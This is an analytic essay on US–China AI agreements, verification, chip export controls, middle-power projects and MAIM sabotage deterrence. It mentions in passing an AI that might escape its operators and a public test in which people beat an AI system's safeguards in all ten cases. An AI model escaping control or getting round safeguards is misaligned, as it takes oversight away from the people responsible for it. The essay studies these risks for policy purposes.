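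Money is probably not the main obstacle. Plan A estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that later equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. If these estimates are right, monitoring would be far cheaper than in Gan's main example, where its cost ends cooperation after 19 months. The two proposals differ most over the other drawback of monitoring, exposed secrets.

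MIRI accepts that inspections might leak sensitive information and considers the risk worth taking. Plan A would have labs publish how they design and train their models, along with running logs of their research, so that inspectors would have fewer secrets to steal. Model weights and customers' conversations would stay private. Rival companies would also read the logs, and they have the skill and motive to spot violations that a visiting official might miss. This is an ingenious answer to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, but it requires labs to give up much of what they want to protect.

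Neither method would help much with weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds that detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons, face severe political obstacles. A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions, like the one Bessent described after Shenzhen, would be much harder to check than a limit on data centres.

### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

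Sensors in declared data centres can't find undeclared ones, so governments would use satellites, intercepted messages, financial records and informers to look for those, as they do already. MIRI's draft explicitly supports separate American and Chinese efforts, so neither country would have to trust an international body. Arms treaties from SALT I to New START similarly forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring. But a government that accuses another of cheating may be unable to prove it without exposing the spy who supplied the evidence.

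*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, plus asylum for the whistleblower's family. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as inspectors already can under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

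Scher suggests letting the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would reassure the host country but discourage honest answers, especially where the researcher could go to prison for giving them. Whistleblowing would probably work better in the United States than in China, so the US government might resent an arrangement that exposed more of its own secrets than of China's.

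### Why research is harder to check than chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a briefing by scientific advisers, calls compute one of the most promising places to check what developers do. Research leaves fewer traces. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers made about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small, and MIRI's draft would let anyone own a cluster twice that size.

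Better methods also undermine limits on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at MIRI's ceiling would produce a model that takes about 240 times as much compute to train today. After ten years, 16 of today's chips could do what now takes nearly a million. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute at once.

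MIRI would therefore restrict research as well as training. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden work. Scher lists 28 measures in all. Auditors could work full time inside the main AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978, and AI tools could screen the companies' code. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is a manageable number to watch.

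Scher guesses that a legal ban alone would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because companies would stop funding it and most researchers would obey. If progress slowed in proportion, ten years under the ban would bring at most as much improvement as one year without it. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers working in secret would eventually need more chips to find out which of their ideas worked at scale.

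But these estimates assume that humans do the research. AI systems are easy to copy and hard to find, and a small one can run on a home computer. Scher points out that governments could monitor AI systems that do research more closely than human researchers without the same privacy objections, but this would help only with the systems they knew about.

Plan A's openness drew criticism for the same reason. When the AI Futures Project announced the plan on LessWrong, one reader objected that researchers who can talk freely will probably find a method efficient enough to make limits on data centres useless. He wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether a lab's AI was safe, though he was open to stricter rules if there was political support for them. Another participant asked how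 a deal could survive if both governments knew of an extremely efficient method and kept it from everyone else, since each could secretly use it.

Plan A also aims to slow the improvement of methods inside the labs, so that progress comes mostly from adding chips. *Additional research for Plan A* explains that methods spread to secret projects but chips don't. This makes the plan more consistent than the critics acknowledge, but it still means publishing the best methods in the world and hoping that nobody outside the audited data centres uses them effectively.

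### How much could stay hidden?

Plan A estimates with 80% confidence that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. The 98.5% figure corresponds to the pessimistic end of that range. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, not counting the chance that someone discovers them later. The team's members disagreed about this part of the work and remain very uncertain about it.

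A hidden stock of that size matters more under MIRI's rules. On paper, 1.5 million H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's ceiling, in about 11 minutes. Real training is less efficient, and Plan A assumes a later date with many more chips, but MIRI's ceiling would still hardly slow a large secret project. It would also stop progress in the rest of the world. Under Plan A, the open projects continue to advance and have about a hundred times as much compute as a secret one, so they should stay ahead. Astral Codex Ten reports that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason Plan A aims to finish by about 2040.

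Kokotajlo answers the claim that a secret project would be faster by arguing that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, today's giant data centres could do it in a few months, and the present race would be even more dangerous than he believes. He is right about the comparison, but it doesn't show that the agreement would work. If progress needs that little compute, the world is in serious danger with or without a deal.

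### How an agreement would end

Finke looked at eight arms and environmental agreements and found none that defined success, the point at which members could safely drop the restrictions. Most only describe how an unhappy member can leave. An AI agreement needs both a definition of success and a way to leave, because most people who want a limit also want the benefits of better AI eventually. If the agreement set a compute ceiling, members could relax it in steps by raising the ceiling.

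Finke rates the possible ways out of an agreement on four qualities: accuracy (whether the restrictions end when the danger has actually fallen), whether everyone can tell that a condition has been met, how much freedom the method leaves each government, and how well it has worked before.

| Way out | Accuracy | Easy to confirm | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
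| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Proof that risks have fallen, such as expert agreement | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

A fixed term is the simplest way to end the agreement because everyone can verify when it expires, but the danger won't necessarily have passed by then. Labs that expected the agreement to lapse would also spend its last months preparing to race.

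Expert judgement comes closer to the real question, but governments would have to agree on what to ask. They could, for example, ask a council whether ending the limits would make human extinction more likely over the next 25 years. A government that worries mainly about unemployment might reject the council's answer, and few governments would let outside scientists decide something so important. Narrower questions are easier to settle, but their answers can mislead. In one test that Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

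A condition for lifting the limits also gives people a reason to manipulate it. Companies that wanted to resume training would work to pass the test whether or not their systems were safe. If the condition were a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident.

Finke recommends combining these approaches. The limits would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by the deadline, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This gives scientists time to work out what "safe enough" means, but a government that wants to race only has to reject every proposal until the time runs out. Finke suggests that it might be enough for only a chosen group of members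 to agree. Five years is much longer than Gan's main example lasts.

A member could leave early, with four months' notice, if something extraordinary happened. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice on the day building started would be free to train again just as the outsider finished.

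The reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that members notice at once. If they discovered the site two months late, they would still be bound for two months after it opened. A shorter notice period would protect them better against outsiders, but it would give the other members less time to prepare if one left in bad faith. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28% had notice periods this short or shorter. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

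MIRI's draft has no planned end date. Members would lift the limits once alignment researchers had a record of several years of solving problems, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for an agreement lasting decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and a long agreement can always end early. Plan A replies that a long agreement is more likely to collapse. Kokotajlo says the modelling behind Plan A favours a pause of close to ten years. He would lengthen it if alignment were going badly, or shorten it if the next American president seemed likely to abandon the deal.

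A collapse would be especially dangerous under Plan A because its members keep building data centres. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls this stored compute "dry tinder". Kokotajlo accepts that countries that were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away if the deal failed in 2033. He would let each side destroy the other's new data centres. Davidson would instead limit the number of chips and let methods improve, because new data centres take time to build. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but points out that nobody can uninvent a method and that safer ways of building AI may need much more compute.

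### Too much power for governments?

Some readers called Plan A's chip controls an "Orwellian dystopia". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies with the story of a Washington insider who found that technology people thought enforcing even an obvious set of rules would require a world dictatorship. Chip controls fall mostly on a few very large companies, while MIRI's research ban would reach much further into private life. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' devices, lie detectors and sting operations, and he expects penalties could include prison.

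Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because under present conditions between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Kokotajlo makes a similar argument for Plan A. If nobody is allowed to start an intelligence explosion, a company that is six months ahead can't turn its lead into control of everyone else. And if labs have to publish how they train their models, neither a president nor a chief executive can easily give the models a secret political agenda.

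Both replies depend on superintelligence being close. For someone who expects it in 50 years, or never, the agreement would give two governments lasting control over the economy's most important machines to prevent a distant danger. One of those governments is a one-party state, and the other abruptly forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June. Publishing the rules and the inspection results would help, and Plan A does more of that than MIRI's draft.

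### Lost benefits

A long halt would delay whatever better AI could do for medicine, science and incomes. MIRI answers that a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry, and that people would keep the AI they already have. This is persuasive to anyone who accepts the 10% figure, but less so to someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand and has a relative with an incurable disease.

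Plan A argues that a slowdown would not feel slow. In its scenario, AI is paused at the level of top human experts, but the economy still doubles every year. Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and a dividend supports the rest. These forecasts are far beyond what mainstream economists expect, but the plan doesn't depend on them. If expert-level AI turned out to be less useful than Plan A predicts, it would probably be less dangerous too, and governments could raise the limit on AI capabilities sooner.

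### A cheap way to slow a rival?

Each government might suspect that the other wanted an agreement mainly to hold it back. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can't remove this suspicion, because the two countries would still disagree about who should be ahead. Plan A would give Chinese labs American methods and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to contain China.

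Kokotajlo agrees that sharing methods is a serious concession to China. In exchange, the United States would lock in its advantage in compute, and diplomats could adjust the bargain until both sides accepted it. He thinks China would gain from an enforced tie because it is losing the race. But he said in July that Chinese leaders probably didn't take loss of control very seriously and believed that time was on their side. If so, they would have little reason to sign. The Qiushi essay in November suggests that they may be starting to take loss of control more seriously.

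Friedman's objection is stronger than the technical ones because better equipment can't resolve it. Plan A would require Beijing to accept permanently having fewer chips than the United States, though Xi has been asking for looser chip controls. It would also require Washington to publish the methods that American labs accuse their Chinese rivals of copying.

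## What can one country or a group of countries do without a global agreement?

Kokotajlo now thinks Plan A, which starts with a deal between the United States and China, should have started with the United States acting alone. In July he told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own labs, see what China does, and press for a deal if China races ahead. He agreed with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that Plan A conceded too much by assuming that Americans wouldn't accept limits on AI unless China did too. Many Americans already want strict rules, whatever other countries do.

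Regulating first would also strengthen the American position in later talks. Chinese officials have asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, and American negotiators could answer better by pointing to a rule already in force than by promising one.

### Slowing down at home

Kokotajlo's main suggestion is a law limiting the share of compute that labs use for research and training. He guesses that this share is about half. The law could cap it at 20% and reserve the other 80% for serving customers. He thinks AI progress would slow by a quarter to a half, and prices would fall slightly because more chips would be available to serve customers. Inspectors would need only a rough idea of what each data centre was doing. He was thinking aloud and has not worked out the details.

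The cut would happen only once. A lab that cut research from 50% to 20% of its compute would keep two-fifths of its research compute. If its total compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, its research compute would return to the old level in about eight months and keep growing. The law would also have to define who counts as a customer. Labs use their own models for much of their research, and a lab that counted its researchers as customers could technically comply without slowing down.

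The usual objection is that China would catch up. Kokotajlo replies that the most effective way to slow Chinese AI is to slow American AI, because Chinese labs owe much of their progress to American ones. Some of what they learn is public. For example, everyone could see that Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents was working and do the same. Chinese labs also distill American models, and Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American companies, though he gives no evidence for this.

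The size of this effect matters a great deal. Suppose American labs are six months ahead, and express each side's speed as a fraction of its normal pace. The lead then lasts for

lead / (follower's speed − leader's speed)

| What American labs do | Lead lasts, if Chinese labs keep their pace | Lead lasts, if Chinese labs slow half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Slow by 25% | 24 months | 48 months |
| Slow by 50% | 12 months | 24 months |
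| Stop | 6 months | 12 months |

A gentler slowdown can last longer, but it doesn't add to the total delay. At any pace, the American labs can give up six months of progress before they lose the lead, or 12 months if Chinese labs slow down half as much as they do. Nobody knows which column of the table is more accurate. The last figure in the table matches the catch-up time in Gan's main example.

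A government could guard against a wrong guess by letting the rule lapse if the best Chinese models came within, say, two months of the best American ones. Epoch AI and Britain's AISI already publish estimates of such gaps, but those estimates could be wrong if a Chinese lab kept its best model private.

### Spending a lead on safety

A developer with a lead can use the time before its rivals catch up to make its systems safer instead of more capable. It could stop training new models for a while, or move chips and researchers to safety work.

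*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks the options by how much political will exists. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation, which allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Plan C depends on a single company that is willing to use its lead of two to nine months for safety work. That company has to hand safety research over to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute. Plan E assumes even less support.

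The difference between Plans B and C is larger than it looks, because a company that stops alone can be overtaken by another American company within a few months. A national rule stops all American companies together, so only the lead over foreign labs matters. But the measured American lead is three to seven months, well short of the one to three years in Plan B. Kokotajlo thinks solving alignment will probably take more than a year, with several halts to reassess or restart training. If he is right, the United States can't get enough time just by using up its current lead.

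Sources also disagree about when a leading developer should use its lead to slow down. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers pausing as soon as developers might be unable to control a smarter system. For a company in Plan C's position, however, it favours accepting some risk of losing control earlier on to leave more time to make the handover to AI safe. Gan's simulations are evidence against this approach, since a late slowdown raised the combined risk. They include the danger from the follower's AI, which a company planning its own handover can easily overlook.

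### Chip export controls

The United States could extend its lead by denying China advanced AI chips. It has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, but it loosened the rules in January 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, and officials now judge each application separately. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half of its sales to American users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

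Under the January rule, it was easier to ship an H200 to China than to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, because officials still presumed they would refuse a licence for the Malaysian shipment. But Chinese companies could generally rent such chips from data centres owned by other firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to stop this. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies a significant amount of compute. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that chips will be passed on.

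According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million points on the government's scale of chip performance, counted across a single data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 H200s. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cluster just under the limit could train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 in two months. Today's frontier models need far more computation, so the threshold should hinder frontier training unless Chinese labs can combine many small rentals. Morrison Foerster also notes that data centres already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

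### How much gets through?

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make up almost half of China's AI compute. One large case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. An Nvidia audit found about 86,000 of the chips but couldn't find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

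By comparison, Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China legally since December 2025. That is probably too low. Six days after he published, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in a single quarter, all from the H200's generation of chips. If it had sold only 40,000 chips, each would have cost $60,000. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China.

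*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to identify routes by which chips reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, enough to power roughly a million H100s, have reached China. The estimate rests partly on private data, but the paper also cites public trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Part of this gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. The prices are stronger evidence, since servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers.

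Even leading Chinese AI labs may depend on these routes. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

The controls still seem to have an effect, since Chinese companies wouldn't go to so much trouble and expense if domestic chips were good enough. The November rule has also changed behaviour quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But they point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

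Better enforcement might not lengthen the lead by much, because in Gan's model most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's ideas. A shortage of chips probably matters more as AI takes over research, since each AI researcher needs chips to run on. The shortage also gives China a reason to build its own chip industry. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts predict that it will do so. A state newspaper has an obvious motive for printing that prediction, but over many years it may well prove right.

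### Do the controls spoil a later deal?

Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably made cooperation less likely, more because of smuggling than because of hurt feelings. If Beijing wanted a deal but didn't know where tens of thousands of smuggled chips were, it couldn't prove that it wasn't hiding them, and Washington would have good reason to be suspicious. He would therefore either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

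However, his own account of China's motives gives a reason to enforce the controls. He expects Beijing to become interested in a deal once it realises that America's advantage in compute will keep it behind. Effective controls would make Beijing realise this sooner, while leaky ones let Chinese leaders keep hoping to catch up.

Trump and Xi agreed on guardrails at the November summit despite the new chip rule, which suggests that chip controls can coexist with safety agreements, at least shallow ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the talks with China. He is well placed to trade concessions on chips for concessions on safety, or the reverse, but Chinese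 officials have little reason to see the safety talks as separate from the contest over chips.

### Protecting weights and research secrets

In Gan's model, slowing the spread of ideas delays the follower more than slowing the growth of its research capacity. Security may therefore be the better tool, and a lab can start improving its own without waiting for Congress or an ally.

Labs have to protect both their models' weights and their training methods. A single theft of weights could wipe out a lead immediately. A rival that stole a training method would still have to get chips and train a model, but could reuse the method for every later model.

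Model weights are easier to guard than methods because the file is so large that stealing it over a slow outgoing connection would take days. A lab could also keep fewer copies and require two people to approve any transfer, though none of these measures is certain to stop the best state hackers. An employee can remember a method and take it elsewhere, so protecting methods means limiting who knows them.

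Such controls hinder research, because researchers who can't discuss their work across teams repeat each other's mistakes. Strict vetting would also exclude many researchers, because American labs employ a large number of foreigners. In an extreme example, the June export order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the company's own models.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a lab is careful. The openness that Plan A would require of labs puts the leader at less of a disadvantage under a verified deal, because the follower has agreed not to race. A country that slowed down alone and was equally open would be giving its methods to rivals that had agreed to nothing. It could instead publish its safety research and the instructions that shape a model's behaviour, and show its training methods only to outside evaluators. Anthropic has come close to this by promising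 evaluators the kind of access its employees have.

The US government is doing less to control exports of model weights than exports of chips. The November rule removed an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The removal changed little in practice because the Trump administration had never enforced the Biden rule, but the government has not replaced the category with anything comparable.

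### Could middle powers build their own frontier AI?

Countries without a leading lab can't slow down frontier AI development, because they haven't reached the frontier. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they reach it together. The plan was published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI. It invites "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computing infrastructure but can't sustain a frontier programme alone, and doesn't list specific members.

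Pooling makes economic sense for training, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. Ten countries that train one model together save most of what they would have spent training ten separately. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

A partnership without the United States would start far behind in computing power. In October 2025, the other G7 countries had AI clusters equivalent to 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The European Union plans to build five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. If it built them all on time and used them only for the partnership, the partnership would have about half as many chips as the United States had in 2025.

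| Abecassis and colleagues' cost projections | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

A group of rich countries could afford these costs, but the estimates may be much too low. They extend past trends, while the blueprint's notes cite a forecast by Amodei of $5–10 billion for a training run by 2026 and another forecast of hundreds of billions for a cluster by 2028. A lab also needs chips for experiments and failed runs. The blueprint counts on more than €20 billion in EU commitments, which is less than a twentieth of what the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026 alone.

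Abecassis and colleagues answer that the partnership doesn't have to match American spending. It could bet on new methods, as DeepSeek did, and specialise in reliable AI for industries that can't tolerate mistakes. They also hope it can recruit top researchers. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the partnership's chances of recruiting them because it includes people who left for American labs years ago and may not want to return. Established academics also tend to be cited more than the engineers who know how to train the newest models.

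It is therefore believable that such a partnership could produce one frontier model, but much less believable that it could stay at the frontier. Even according to the blueprint, keeping up would probably require much more investment. Governments would also have to agree on sites, budgets and contracts while private labs release new models every few weeks. A project that trailed by a year could still be useful to its members, but they might do better to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trails by much less.

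In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues warned that a frontier state could cut off access to its models, and the export order of June 2026 did so. Yet a joint project wouldn't end this dependence, because it would still need chips from American companies. The US government could refuse to license them if it saw the project as a rival or a security risk.

### Pax Silica and shared testing

The United States has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration, and India joined in February 2026. Members agree to cooperate on investment and to reduce their dependence on risky suppliers, which in practice means China, but they don't promise to limit AI.

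Pax Silica is better placed than the Oxford partnership to affect the race because its members already make much of the equipment and memory that AI chips need. It now uses this strength to help the United States stay ahead. That could support a slowdown if Washington ever wanted one, since a longer lead gives more time for safety work. But members have little power to insist on a slowdown. Singapore helped found the group, yet the November rule treats it as one of five countries that pose a diversion risk.

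The national testing institutes deal more directly with safety, but they can't make anyone act on their findings. Their joint tests could show several governments at once that a model is dangerous, which a lab would find harder to dismiss than one country's finding. But the institutes depend on labs to provide the models. They would have more influence if their governments barred labs from selling models they won't submit for testing.

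### Restraint or one more racer?

Middle powers do have ways to put pressure on the leaders.

| Lever | Who holds it | What they could demand | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip equipment and memory | The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Limits on frontier training in return for supplies | Existing factories keep running, and Washington can retaliate |
| Market access | Above all the EU | Safety tests before a model goes on sale | A lab can use a dangerous model internally without selling it |
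| Talent | Countries that educate leading researchers | Better safety practices from labs that want to recruit | Researchers choose their own employers |
| Sites for data centres | Countries with land and spare electricity | Monitoring of how the chips are used | Companies can build elsewhere |

Control over chip equipment is the strongest leverage because it could slow American and Chinese labs alike. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling new lithography machines, the growth of advanced chip production would eventually slow everywhere. But this would take years to affect AI and would damage the Dutch economy immediately. ASML's machines also contain American parts, and the countries that control chip equipment rely on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to restrict sales against American wishes, even if they are alarmed about AI.

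Restricting market access is a more practical option. The EU can already fine developers, and American labs want European customers. A shared rule among the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Canada would be harder to ignore than European law alone. Labs might delay releases in those countries, as some technology companies have already done in Europe. The governments would then have to explain to voters and businesses why their countries had worse AI than the Americans. They would also risk retaliation. The November chip rule lists import restrictions among the possible penalties for countries that merely tolerate evasion.

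The Oxford blueprint would mostly add another competitor to the AI race. It promises members economic growth, stronger armed forces and a larger say in global rules, and it commits them to responsible development. But it sets no capability level at which they would stop, and it would require nothing similar of the United States or China. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors usually make the outcome more dangerous. A third project near the frontier would also make a two-country deal harder to keep, because both countries would have to worry about a lab that hadn't signed it.

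A slow and underfunded project would do little harm of this kind, but it would give its members little influence over the leaders. The members could make a stronger project safer by publishing a capability limit, inviting American and Chinese inspectors to check that they kept to it, and allowing foreign models into their markets only if the developers accepted the same limit. The blueprint leaves open whether members would license their models or release the weights openly. If they released the weights of a frontier model, every follower could download it the same day, and any country using its lead to slow down and work on safety would lose that lead.

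## Could threats of retaliation take the place of an agreement?

A country that slows down alone needs a way to stop its rivals from overtaking it, and it could threaten to sabotage their AI projects. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in 2025 that great powers would make such threats whether or not they signed an agreement. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In their account, a state that saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI would disrupt the rival's project, and because both sides would expect this, neither would try to dominate.

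Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* why a state might take such a risk. If only one country had superintelligence, it could invent weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces. No promise of peaceful use would reassure them. If the country lost control of its AI, its allies would be in danger too.

For a threat of retaliation to work, a government has to see what its rival is building and make clear what it won't tolerate. It also needs the means to set the project back, and the rival has to believe it would use them. The government must also be able to act without starting a war.

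The argument for MAIM assumes that a lead in AI can turn into dominance. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single advance would be enough. A country might need to be many steps ahead, which is hard when rivals can copy or steal its models. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) cites MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that once AI does its own research, a lead of a few months could quickly become enormous. If they are wrong, governments have less to fear from a race and less need for MAIM.

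### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it afterwards. Wildeford and Delaney compare the two point by point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A missile launch | Some point in a gradual improvement |
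| Warning | Usually enough time to respond | Perhaps none, if the project is hidden |
| Knowing whom to blame | Clear | Difficult after a cyberattack |
| Ability to respond after an attack | Very likely to survive | Unknown |
| Effect of the response | Near-certain devastation | Possibly only a delay |
| Control of the weapon | Warheads do nothing until someone fires them | An advanced AI might escape its operators |
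| Shared understanding | Strong | Weak so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja object that the standard used in this table is the wrong one for MAIM. Nuclear deterrence is a threat to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM is a threat to stop a project before it succeeds. A state doesn't have to survive a first strike to do that, and the risk of sabotage can discourage states from pursuing a project even if nobody could tell who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

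This answers some of the objections, but the comparison with Iran raises another, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and the United States and China both do. A government that sabotages a data centre also has to guess what its rival would have built there, whereas one that retaliates knows an attack took place.

### What a rival can see

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries will find it harder to watch each other's progress than MAIM's inventors admit. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, also doubts that a great power would recognise the critical threshold before its rival reached superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws. A model can also improve a great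 deal after its main training, when developers give it better tools, and a foreign spy would have to judge all this from a distance.

The MAIM proposal does include a line, called an intelligence recursion. A country would cross it by having a huge number of AI systems design their successors with no human researchers involved. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. MIRI answers that it might go much faster, and that a line so close to the danger leaves no room for mistakes. A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. That problem has become more concrete since 2025, because labs now use their own models for much of their research. A rival would have to decide when the remaining human work had stopped mattering.

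Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work even when the line for retaliation is imprecise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is good evidence that vague threats can deter deliberate attacks, such as shutting down a power grid. But a lab that makes its coding model somewhat better at research could cross a foreign government's line without anyone in its own country realizing it had.

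MAIM was also meant to let states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see, and it could see it only after the inspections had begun. It could instead threaten something else the rival values, but that would be blackmail, which the rival would have good reason to resist.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute. Other countries could see whether anyone had crossed it, and sabotage would have more time to work. But such a line would forbid a great deal of useful AI, and governments that could agree on it would be close to agreeing on a treaty.

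### How long would the damage last?

Frontier AI is vulnerable to sabotage for now, because it depends on data centres that cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground, and on chips from a fragile supply chain. But a developer can go back to a saved copy of a model, move its work elsewhere and rebuild. According to MIRI, even the Stuxnet cyberattack probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. In war games cited in the same MIRI essay, the American and Chinese players sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. The sample is small and these were only games, but the players had little reason to hold back. Sabotage also can't remove open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because copies are already all over the world.

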